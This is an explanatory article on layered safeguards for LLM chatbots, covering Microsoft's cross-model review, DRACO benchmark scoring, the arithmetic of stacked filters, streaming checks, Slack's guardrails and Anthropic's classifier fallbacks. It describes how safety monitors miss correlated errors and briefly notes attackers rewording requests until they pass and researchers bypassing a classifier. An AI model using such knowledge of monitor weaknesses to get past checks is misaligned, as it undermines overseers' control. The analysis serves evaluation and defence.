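I think the case for using a second model is stronger when it has evidence to read. When it checks from memory whether ten tablets is the limit, its answer comes only from training similar to the first model's. If it is also given the leaflet, it can find the stated limit of eight, even if it learned ten in training.

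### Microsoft's Critique: GPT writes and Claude reviews

Microsoft introduced a product built on this idea on 30 March 2026. Researcher, a tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot, searches the web and a company's files and writes long reports with citations. In a mode called Critique, OpenAI's GPT plans the research and writes a draft, and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before the user sees it. According to a post on Microsoft's blog, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), Claude checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers everything the user asked for, and whether each key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source.

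Claude then produces an improved version of the report. Critique therefore edits as well as checks, but the post doesn't mention a further check of the edited text. A separate mode called Council shows complete reports from GPT and Claude side by side, with a summary of where they agree. Because models often share mistakes, agreement between the two isn't proof that they are right.

Critique is still a preview as of early October 2026. In April, Microsoft (2026) planned a general release for July, but by August it had postponed the release to December. Only organisations in Frontier, Microsoft's programme for early access to experimental features, can use Critique. Users also need a paid Copilot licence, and their administrators must allow Anthropic's models, according to Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026). Where administrators allow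 those models, Critique is the default, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*.

### How DRACO scores a report

Microsoft's evidence comes from DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks that Perplexity, an AI search company, published with academic researchers. The tasks started as real requests to Perplexity's research tool, chosen from those where users had been unhappy with an answer (*DRACO*, 2026). A language model then removed personal details and made the requests more specific.

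Experts then wrote a marking scheme for each task, with about 39 criteria on average. A judge model decides whether the report meets each one. Each criterion has a weight, and the weight is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all positive criteria

with a minimum of 0% and a maximum of 100%. If the positive criteria are worth 100 points in total, and a report earns 60 of them but also has a fault worth −25, it scores 35%. The penalty for a dangerous medical recommendation can be as large as −500, enough to wipe out most scores.

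About half of the criteria concern factual accuracy, but nearly all of these describe facts that the report should contain. On average, a task has 20.1 positive accuracy criteria and only 0.4 negative ones. A report can therefore gain accuracy points by adding a missing fact, but may lose none for a false statement that the experts didn't anticipate. Correcting a wrong figure raises the score only if the criteria include that figure.

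### What Microsoft's 7 points measure

Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the DRACO paper. The standard error was 1.90, which gives a likely range of roughly 3 to 11 points, so the lead is probably real. But that system was Perplexity's research tool running on Claude Opus 4.6, which differs from Researcher in its search tools, instructions and main model. The lead is therefore a difference between two companies' products and doesn't show how much Claude's review adds. Axios reported that the approach "enabled" a score 13.8% higher, which is easy to misread as the effect of the review. That figure is the same 7.0-point lead as a percentage of Perplexity's score of 50.4.

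Microsoft did run a more useful test, in which it compared Researcher with and without Critique on the same tasks:

| What the judge rated | Gain from Critique |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | +3.33 |
| Presentation quality | +3.04 |
| Factual accuracy | +2.58 |

gauravanand also reports a significant improvement in citation quality, but the text gives no number for it. In eight of the ten subject areas, the overall improvement was statistically significant. The review therefore does seem to improve reports as DRACO measures them, but more by making them fuller and better presented than by making them more accurate.

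The units of these gains are unclear. *Microsoft Refines Research Agent's Depth, Quality By Tapping Anthropic and OpenAI Models* (Smith, 2026) reports them as improvements of 32% for breadth and depth and 46% for presentation. For a gain of 3.33 to be 32%, the score without Critique must have been about 10 for breadth and depth, and the same calculation gives about 7 for presentation. Those are very low for scores out of 100, so the gains may be in points from the marking scheme. In that case, factual accuracy contributed at most 29% of the total gain, although half of the criteria assess it.

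A language model graded all of these reports, namely OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Since another OpenAI model wrote the drafts, the judge might favour them. Microsoft chose GPT-5.2 because it was the strictest of the three judges in the DRACO paper, and the paper's scores show how much depends on that choice:

| System graded | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
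| Perplexity with Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Google's Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI's o3 Deep Research | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |

All three judges ranked the same four systems at the top in the same order, which supports *DRACO*'s claim that the ranking is stable, but they disagreed about the order lower down. Google's judge scored OpenAI's o3 5.4 points above Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the two almost equally, and Anthropic's judge scored Claude Opus 4.5 9.3 points above o3. So Anthropic's judge may have favoured an Anthropic model, but these figures show no sign that GPT-5.2 favours OpenAI's. In the comparison with and without Critique, GPT wrote the draft both times, so a preference for its style should have largely cancelled out.

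A more serious gap is that Microsoft added a second round of work and gave it to a different company's model, without testing the two changes separately. If GPT had reviewed its own draft with the same instructions, the scores might have risen by almost as much, which would mean that most of the gain came from the extra round and not from Claude's independence. FINCH-ZK's test did separate the two, and the other models mainly reduced false alarms.

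Microsoft could find out by running the same drafts through a GPT reviewer and a Claude reviewer, and having people label each claim as true or false before and after each review. That would show how many false claims each reviewer removed, left in and added. A pharmacy that wants a second model to check its chatbot could do the same with a few hundred of the chatbot's answers about doses and a pharmacist to label them.

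## Where does each control fail, and what is gained by combining them?

A fact-checking model that makes the same errors as the model that wrote the text adds less protection than you would expect from its test scores. The same is true of any control placed behind another, so the gain from using all three depends on which mistakes each one makes.

The table compares the three controls, using the pharmacy's examples. "No figure" means that none of the tests described so far measured the entry.

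| | Keyword filter | Best-of-n selection | Claim check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The characters in a request or an answer | The request and every finished draft | The claims in one answer, usually alongside documents |
| What it is meant to stop | Listed words, names and numbers | Drafts worse than the best one available | Claims that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support |
| Typical false alarm | "My son may have taken an overdose" | A helpful draft that loses to "Ask a pharmacist" | A true claim about ibuprofen that the leaflet leaves out |
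| Typical miss | "I don't want to wake up tomorrow. How many of these would it take?" | A polite, detailed draft with the wrong dose | A wrong dose that the evidence or the checker also has wrong |
| Measured errors | No figure for a word list alone | In one test, 58% of attacks succeeded, against 90% without selection | Between 2% and nearly half of flawed answers missed, depending on the system |
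| Added cost | Almost none | About n times the writing, plus n scores | One or more extra model runs per answer |
| Added delay | Less than a millisecond | No figure | From 76 milliseconds to 5 seconds |
| Can it explain a verdict? | Yes, by naming the entry that matched | No, each draft just gets a number | Partly, by showing the claim and the passage |
| Time to correct it | Minutes | No figure, but the scorer needs retraining | Minutes to replace a document, no figure for retraining the checker |

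The "minutes" are estimates of the work involved, not measurements. The low miss rates for claim checks come from HallDetect, which also flags many sound answers.

Closed services such as Azure's return a verdict without the probability behind it. François and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can therefore calculate such a service's average precision, which summarises a filter's precision across all thresholds.

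A trained classifier is the usual alternative to a word list, but it is slower to correct and its decisions are harder to explain. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), narrowing one classifier took "several weeks", including consulting experts and testing the retrained version. Anthropic tells developers which category of classifier blocked a request, but not which words were responsible. Those words may not even be the user's own, because the classifiers also read files, web search results and anything else that the model reads.

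### Harm and falsehood are different faults

Suppose a customer writes, "I don't want to wake up tomorrow. How many of these would it take?" and the chatbot replies with an accurate number. A claim check passes the answer because the number agrees with a medical reference. The keyword filter may pass it too, since a number followed by "tablets" looks like any other dose. Of the controls discussed so far, a harm classifier that reads the question and the answer together has the best chance of stopping it.

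Suppose another customer asks for the daily maximum and gets this reply: "You can take up to ten tablets in 24 hours. Do ask your pharmacist if anything is unclear!" A harm classifier will probably pass it, because the tone is friendly and the advice sounds careful. The claim check finds a maximum of eight in the leaflet and flags the answer.

The wrong dose is also harmful, but a harm classifier could recognise that only if it had learned the right dose, and it would then be checking facts from memory, without the leaflet. Best-of-n selection could help with either answer or neither, depending on what people looked for when they compared the scorer's training examples.

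This matters for deciding what to add. Suppose a chatbot would give 1,000 bad answers without any controls. Half are accurate but dangerous, and half are polite but false. A harm filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones and none of the false ones, and a claim check does the reverse:

| Controls | Dangerous answers released | False answers released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm filter | 50 | 500 | 550 |
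| Two harm filters with unrelated mistakes | 5 | 500 | 505 |
| Harm filter and claim check | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A second harm filter stops another 45 bad answers, and a claim check stops another 450. However, the chatbot with one control of each kind has no backup, so if the claim check misses a wrong dose, nothing else is likely to catch it.

### The arithmetic of layers

Several controls aimed at the same fault can back each other up, but their false alarms accumulate. Take three layers, any of which can block a request, and let each wrongly stop 1% of good requests. If they never stop the same request, they stop 3% in total. If their mistakes are unrelated, they stop

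1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

If they always stop the same requests, the total remains 1%.

A harmful request gets through only if every layer misses it. If each layer misses 10% and the mistakes are unrelated, 0.1³, or 0.1%, get through. If all three miss the same requests, 10% still get through, and the company has paid for two layers that do nothing. For a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, this gives:

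| | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Three layers, unrelated mistakes | 1 | 29,671 | 3.3% |
| Three layers, identical mistakes | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

Even in the best case for safety, the two extra layers catch 99 more harmful requests and stop nearly 20,000 more harmless ones.

Real layers usually fall somewhere in between, and the share of harmful requests that gets through is

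m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Here m₁ is the share that the first layer misses, m₂ is the share of those that the second layer also misses, and m₃ is the share of the remainder that the third layer misses. If these are 10%, 50% and 80%, then 4% get through. Each layer might still miss only 10% when the company tests it separately, and multiplying those rates would give 0.1%, which is 40 times too low. To measure m₂, the company has to test the second layer on the requests that the first one missed. Language models tend to share errors, so m₂ is likely to be higher than the second layer's ordinary miss rate.

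Layers work less well against deliberate attacks than against ordinary traffic, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until it passes all of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that none of the company's safeguards is perfect alone, but argues that together they make misuse very difficult. One of these safeguards looks for patterns of misuse after the model has answered, so it doesn't delay or block answers to good requests.

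A company can also block a request only when two layers agree, as two-stage classifiers do. This makes false alarms rarer but misses more common. Two unrelated layers with the rates above would wrongly stop 0.01% of good requests and miss 19% of harmful ones. The first stage therefore needs a very low threshold for flagging requests.

Draft selection can also reduce the harm from a claim check's false alarms. A false alarm blocks the whole answer if the chatbot checks only the winning draft, but removes just one option if it checks all four drafts and then picks the best of those that pass. A checker that wrongly flags 23% of true answers, as in the earlier example with five claims, would flag all four true drafts only about 0.3% of the time if its mistakes were unrelated. But its mistakes will often be related. For example, if all four drafts mention ibuprofen and the leaflet doesn't, the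 checker may flag every one of them.

Checking four drafts takes four times as much computation as checking one and, as with a score threshold, creates more chances for a bad draft to pass.

### Checking an answer while the user reads it

A complete check needs the finished answer, but many chatbots show the text as the model writes it. A company can hold the answer back until the check is done, check and release it in portions, or show the text immediately and retract it if the check fails.

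Suppose an answer has 15 sentences of 20 tokens each, and the model writes 50 tokens per second. The check takes 76 milliseconds, the typical time for HaluGate's full check:

| Method | First words appear after | Number of checks | What the customer can see before a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the answer | 6.1 seconds | 1 | Nothing |
| Check each sentence | 0.5 seconds | 15 | The sentences that have passed |
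| Retract afterwards | 0.02 seconds | 1 | The whole answer |

When a chatbot holds an answer for checking, nearly all of the delay comes from writing it, so even an instant check would leave the customer waiting six seconds. A chatbot that chooses among finished drafts already has to wait for them, so adding a claim check makes the wait only slightly longer.

*SentGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's response after every sentence. The system examines the text so far while the model writes the next sentence, and the screen shows only sentences that have passed. As long as a check takes less time than writing a sentence, the user notices a delay only at the start.

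*SentGuard* presents checking after each sentence as a compromise between checking after every token and checking once at the end. Checking after every token stops a bad answer soonest, but the example answer would need 300 checks. Run one after another at 76 milliseconds each, they would take almost 23 seconds, nearly four times as long as writing the answer. If checks are slow, even checking after each sentence is impractical. At three seconds per check, which is possible when a large model is the judge, 15 checks in a row would take 45 seconds, whereas holding the answer until it is complete and checking it once would take nine.

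A check that reads only part of an answer can also misjudge it. If an answer says "Some websites say you can take ten tablets a day. That is wrong, and the maximum is eight," a claim check that reads only the first sentence may flag it. A check can also act too late when several sentences are harmless individually but dangerous together, because the customer has already seen the first ones by the time it detects the danger. To prepare SentGuard for incomplete text, its developers cut full conversations into partial answers, each one sentence longer than the last, and labelled the safety of each.

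*Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests StreamGuard, a guard meant to forecast harm before it appears in the text. The researchers measure delay by comparing the guard's average decision time with the time the model needs to write one token, which is 20 milliseconds at 50 tokens per second. A guard that runs after every token and takes longer than this will delay the answer, unless the chatbot shows text the guard hasn't yet approved.

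The researchers also test how early StreamGuard stops 813 unsafe answers. The labels mark only the sentence in which the harm begins, so the test can show roughly how early a guard reacts, but not exactly how many harmful words a user would have seen.

Showing an answer immediately and retracting it if it fails a check gives the customer the fastest start but the least protection. There is no figure for how much people read before a retraction, but someone looking for a dose can find it in a second. For the pharmacy, a mixture may work best. The chatbot could show ordinary sentences as soon as they pass a quick harm check, and hold any sentence with a dose until it has checked the dose against the leaflet.

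### Slack's guardrails

Slack, a messaging service for workplaces, combines several layers in its AI features. Slack lists six:

- content thresholds to prevent hallucinations (invented statements)
- safety instructions in the prompt
- measures against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in the text it reads
- URL filtering against phishing
- checks on the format of the output
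- content safety filters

These work on top of the safeguards in the language models Slack uses. Some act before a request reaches the model, and Slack can also change or block the finished answer. The list doesn't include choosing among drafts. Slack doesn't say whether its content filters use word lists or classifiers, or how often each layer is wrong.

Administrators can adjust only the content safety filters, which apply to the assistant Slackbot, to AI search and to a feature that builds automated workflows from a description. They have three settings:

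| Setting | What it is meant to block |
|---|---|
| Maximum | Everything in the default setting, plus profiling of individual employees, such as their performance or protected characteristics |
| Default | Prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity |
| None | Nothing beyond what the other guardrails block |

If somebody asks Slackbot who their least productive colleague is, it declines and may suggest a different question. Slack says most users whose requests fail a check get an AI-written reply like this, which is more useful than a stock message when the check is wrong.

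Slack lets administrators relax the filters because they can block legitimate work, such as questions about company policy or searches for security information. A security team that reads about attacks all day might therefore choose the "None" setting. But the published settings don't let an administrator allow security questions while keeping the hate-speech filter, so the team has to accept the false alarms or give up all the filters.

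The hallucination thresholds stay on even under "None". It makes sense to treat falsehood differently from harm, because companies can reasonably disagree about which subjects their employees may discuss, but hardly any would want more invented answers.

### Passing a blocked request to a weaker model

Anthropic's 2026 models often respond to a flag by handing the request to a less capable model, which the company calls a fallback. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, can give significant help to somebody developing a biological weapon, according to Anthropic's tests. The company launched it with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most people who asked them had good reasons. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

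According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and a similar help page for Fable, flagged requests currently go to these models:

| Model the user chose | Flagged biology requests | Flagged cybersecurity requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 4.8 |

Users see a notice that the model has changed, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. If they turn automatic switching off, the conversation pauses until they edit the request or choose another model. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, with no fallback.

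A fallback makes a false alarm much cheaper, which in turn makes it reasonable to flag more requests. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. H is the damage if the strong model answers a harmful request, h is the damage if the request goes to the fallback instead, and C is the cost of diverting a harmless request. Diverting a request is worthwhile if

p × (H − h) > (1 − p) × C

Suppose H is 1,000. If the alternative is a stock message, h is 0 and C might be 10, so the company should divert requests with a probability of harm above about 1%. If the alternative is a good answer from a slightly weaker model, C might be only 1. Even if that answer could do a little harm, say h = 50, the limit drops to about 0.1%.

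Anthropic doesn't publish such a calculation, but it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also retrained Fable's cybersecurity classifier after Amazon researchers found a way around it. The new version blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

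Less disruptive false alarms can still be a nuisance, and Anthropic has since narrowed the biology classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the update of 7 August 2026 reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, a figure that includes any justified fallbacks. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research questions, but doesn't report how often it misses them.

One false alarm can also affect the rest of a conversation. After a fallback, the weaker model stays selected until the user switches back. Even then, the original request can trigger another fallback because it is still in the conversation. The user may also have to pay. Anthropic charges for biology requests that Opus 5 or 5.5 blocks before writing anything, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it charges separately for the fallback model's answer. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity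 requests blocked before the model writes anything. The categories it charges for had the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026, but it doesn't give the rates.

Fallbacks also make refusal rates harder to compare. A company that starts using them will refuse fewer requests even if its classifier makes as many mistakes as before.

If the pharmacy built its chatbot on one of these models through Anthropic's programming interface, it would have to set up the fallback itself. Without one, the interface would return a stop reason instead of a finished answer, and the pharmacy would have to decide what the customer sees. A weaker model would be a poor fallback for the pharmacy's own checks, because knowing less makes a model less dangerous on weapons research but no safer on paracetamol doses. In the formula, h would be at least as large as H, so switching would achieve nothing. The pharmacy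 would do better to fall back on a pharmacist or a passage from the leaflet.

### What the EU's Code of Practice says about filtering

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mentions filtering but sets no accuracy requirement for it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code, dated 10 July 2025, as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

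That chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Its chairs wrote it assuming this would mean about 5–15 companies, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. Signatories promise safeguards that are "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter's eight examples of safeguards include "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs", but also cleaning the training data and giving access only to approved users, so a company could follow the Code without using any filter.

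The chapter sets no maximum rate for misses or false alarms. Instead, companies define their own measurable levels of risk, decide which are acceptable and leave a safety margin in case somebody gets around their safeguards. They must test whether the safeguards work as planned, how far people have got around them and how likely their effectiveness is to change. They report the safeguards and their limitations to the EU's AI Office. A company with a weak filter would therefore have to justify relying on it, but the Code sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether the filter has failed.

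False alarms get little attention. The introduction encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", which would favour a precise classifier over one that blocks almost all biology questions. But this is an aim with no numerical limit, whereas China's standard caps wrongly refused test questions at 5%.

The Code's copyright chapter, which covers all general-purpose models, also applies to outputs. It requires signatories to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training material, as quoted by COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain. A filter that compares answers with protected texts could be one such safeguard.

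None of this specifies how accurate the pharmacy's controls have to be. The safety chapter addresses companies that provide models, not those that build chatbots with them. It requires every signatory to consider four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter mentions a tendency to hallucinate only as a possible source of such risks, so a wrong paracetamol dose for one customer is well outside its main focus.
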